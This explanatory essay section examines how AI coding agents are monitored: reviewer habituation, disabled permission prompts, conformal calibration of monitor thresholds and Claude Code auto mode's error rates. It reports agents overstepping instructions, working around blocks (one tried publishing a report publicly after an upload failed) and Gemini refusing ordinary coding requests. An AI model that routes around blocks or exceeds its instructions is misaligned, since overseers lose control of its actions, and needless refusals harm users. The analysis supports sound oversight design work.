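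Reviewers also seem to relax over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from agents on GitHub, across 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of the reviews to the latest.

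Approval rates may have risen because the agents improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality to rule this out. They favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code also needs fewer comments, so this evidence isn't decisive. The same ambiguity comes up in interviews and other research on permission decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

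### Developers who switch the prompts off

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative permission prompts to 31. For instance, a user who is shown only `python3 setup.py` has to decide whether to approve the script without seeing its contents.

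An unnecessary prompt can therefore cause users to lose the protection of every later one. It can also create a new leak, as when choosing "don't ask again" in Claude Code saved passwords in its settings files. iTnews reports that Apiiro advised developers to approve patterns of commands rather than exact ones, which keeps passwords out of the file. But Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had broad rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any Python program and so, in practice, almost anything.

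Exceptions can also remain after the false alarms that prompted them have stopped. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that the exclusions security teams add to detection rules to suppress false positives accumulate and persist.

Fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or blocked every action themselves. Others first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group.

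They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and most of the overreach that got through did so because they approved it when asked. The two designs differed in more than the number of prompts, and 18 actions may be too few to tire anyone. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will check prompts more closely when a monitor leaves them fewer to answer.

### Calibrating on harmless outputs

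Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can turn a threshold set on harmless outputs into a guarantee about the false positive rate:

1. The operator collects $n$ harmless outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and computes the monitor's score $s$ for each.
2. For a new output $x$, the monitor counts how many of those scores are at least as high as the new one.
3. It adds one to that count and divides by $n+1$:

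$$r(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

4. It flags the output if $r(x)$ is no greater than the chosen false positive rate $\alpha$.

With 999 harmless outputs and $\alpha$ at 1%, the monitor flags a new output if nine or fewer of their scores equal or exceed its own. If the new output is harmless and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten and being flagged.

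The argument works for any score, even a useless one, so it guarantees nothing about recall. The smallest value $r(x)$ can take is $1/(n+1)$, so 999 samples can't support an $\alpha$ below 0.1%. For 0.01%, the operator needs 9,999. The guarantee also covers only the average false positive rate across all harmless suggestions. If nine-tenths of them are routine code that never scores high, an overall rate of 1% means a rate of 10% on the remaining tenth.

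The "from the same source" condition is the one that fails in practice. If the developers start a new kind of work and unfamiliar domains now push a fifth of the harmless suggestions over the threshold, the false positive rate is at least 20%, whatever $\alpha$ was. A model update can have a similar effect. The operator can recalibrate on recent output, but someone must first collect it and remove the bad cases.

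Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions from the company's employees. It also reports that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions.

Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested Claude Code's auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 scenarios involving infrastructure tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. Many of the requests were deliberately ambiguous. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (19.8%). It blocked almost the same share of dangerous actions (19%) as harmless ones, so a block was no evidence that an action was dangerous.

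Auto mode may still be useful in ordinary work. The benchmark was a stress test, and a Claude model labelled the actions, with some human verification. Some of the misses may have been edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running its classifier. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. But a company whose engineers mostly do such infrastructure tasks couldn't rely on the 0.4% figure.

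### How many samples a low rate requires

A test with no false alarms doesn't show that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is $F$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent harmless outputs is $(1-F)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, 1,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm therefore support a rate below 0.3%, and 30,000 support a rate below 0.01%. That is about the rate needed for 90% precision at a base rate of 0.1%. A single false alarm among the 30,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.016%.

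The outputs have to be independent, but 30,000 suggestions from one project aren't, because they repeat the same names and patterns. A sample from many projects is therefore more useful than a larger sample from a few.

False alarms are fairly easy to count, because reviewers only have to examine the outputs that the monitor flags. Counting misses takes much more work. If 0.1% of suggestions are bad, reviewers have to read about 300,000 to find 300 bad ones. Testers therefore often plant bad examples, as Anthropic did with its dangerous prompts, but planted examples may be easier to recognise than real ones.

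Anthropic's test of real overeager actions was small for the same reason. The 17% miss rate means about nine of the 52 actions were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 0.4% false positive rate is much more certain, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 0.5% for the kind of work the company's employees do.

### What each response makes an error cost

The costs in the threshold formula depend on what the monitor does after it flags something.

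| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The developer loses a moment and trusts the next warning less | The harm stops only if the developer acts |
| Block | The developer loses a good suggestion, or an agent has to try again | The output does no harm, but an agent may find another way to do the same thing |
| Rewrite | Working code may break without anyone noticing | The fix takes none of the developer's attention |
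| Check again | The second check takes time and computation | The second check may wrongly clear the output |

Warnings do the least damage when they are wrong, but they are easy to ignore. Google's Clang compiler team found that developers ignored its warnings, so it fixed every existing case of a problem in the company's code and then turned the warning into an error that stops the program from compiling. This only works for checks that are almost never wrong.

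Blocking a person's request is disruptive, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals of ordinary coding requests showed, but blocking an agent can be much less so. When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to Claude, which usually finds a safer way to continue. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 independently checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. If each wrong block ended the session, few long tasks would finish, but Claude usually needs only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is present.

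The retry has its own risk, because agents look for another route when something fails. A monitor that blocks one route therefore has to be able to recognise the next. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked that too.

Rewriting works best when the replacement is right whatever the original was. If a monitor replaces a hardcoded key with a line that reads an environment variable, the code is better whether the key was fabricated, memorised or copied, so the monitor doesn't have to distinguish these cases. But if the supposed key was a file's fingerprint that the program needs, replacing it breaks the program. A silent rewrite can also hide a real, leaked key that its owner should revoke. Showing developers the change avoids both problems but takes some of their attention.

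A second check lets the first one be overcautious. Auto mode's first stage is a quick yes-or-no judgement, and a slower stage with step-by-step reasoning re-examines whatever it flags. With both stages, the false positive rate fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, while the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. Applied to 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, those rates give:

| | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms | Precision |
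|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 780 false alarms for each additional miss. If a false alarm cost $3 and a miss cost $3,000, or 1,000 times as much, the first stage alone would be cheaper under the cost formula. But the first stage flags one harmless action in twelve, and people who received that many alarms would soon stop reading them.

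A person adds little as the last check on routine commands. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Isolating the agent may help more, because it leaves people fewer decisions to make. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox, with automatic approval inside it, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Safety then depends on the sandbox's settings, since a command that can reach the company's real database can delete it.

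Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People may review these changes better than routine commands, because such decisions are rarer and easier to understand. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans probably need changing more often than commands do, but the gap suggests that people who approve permission requests without reading them will still read plans.
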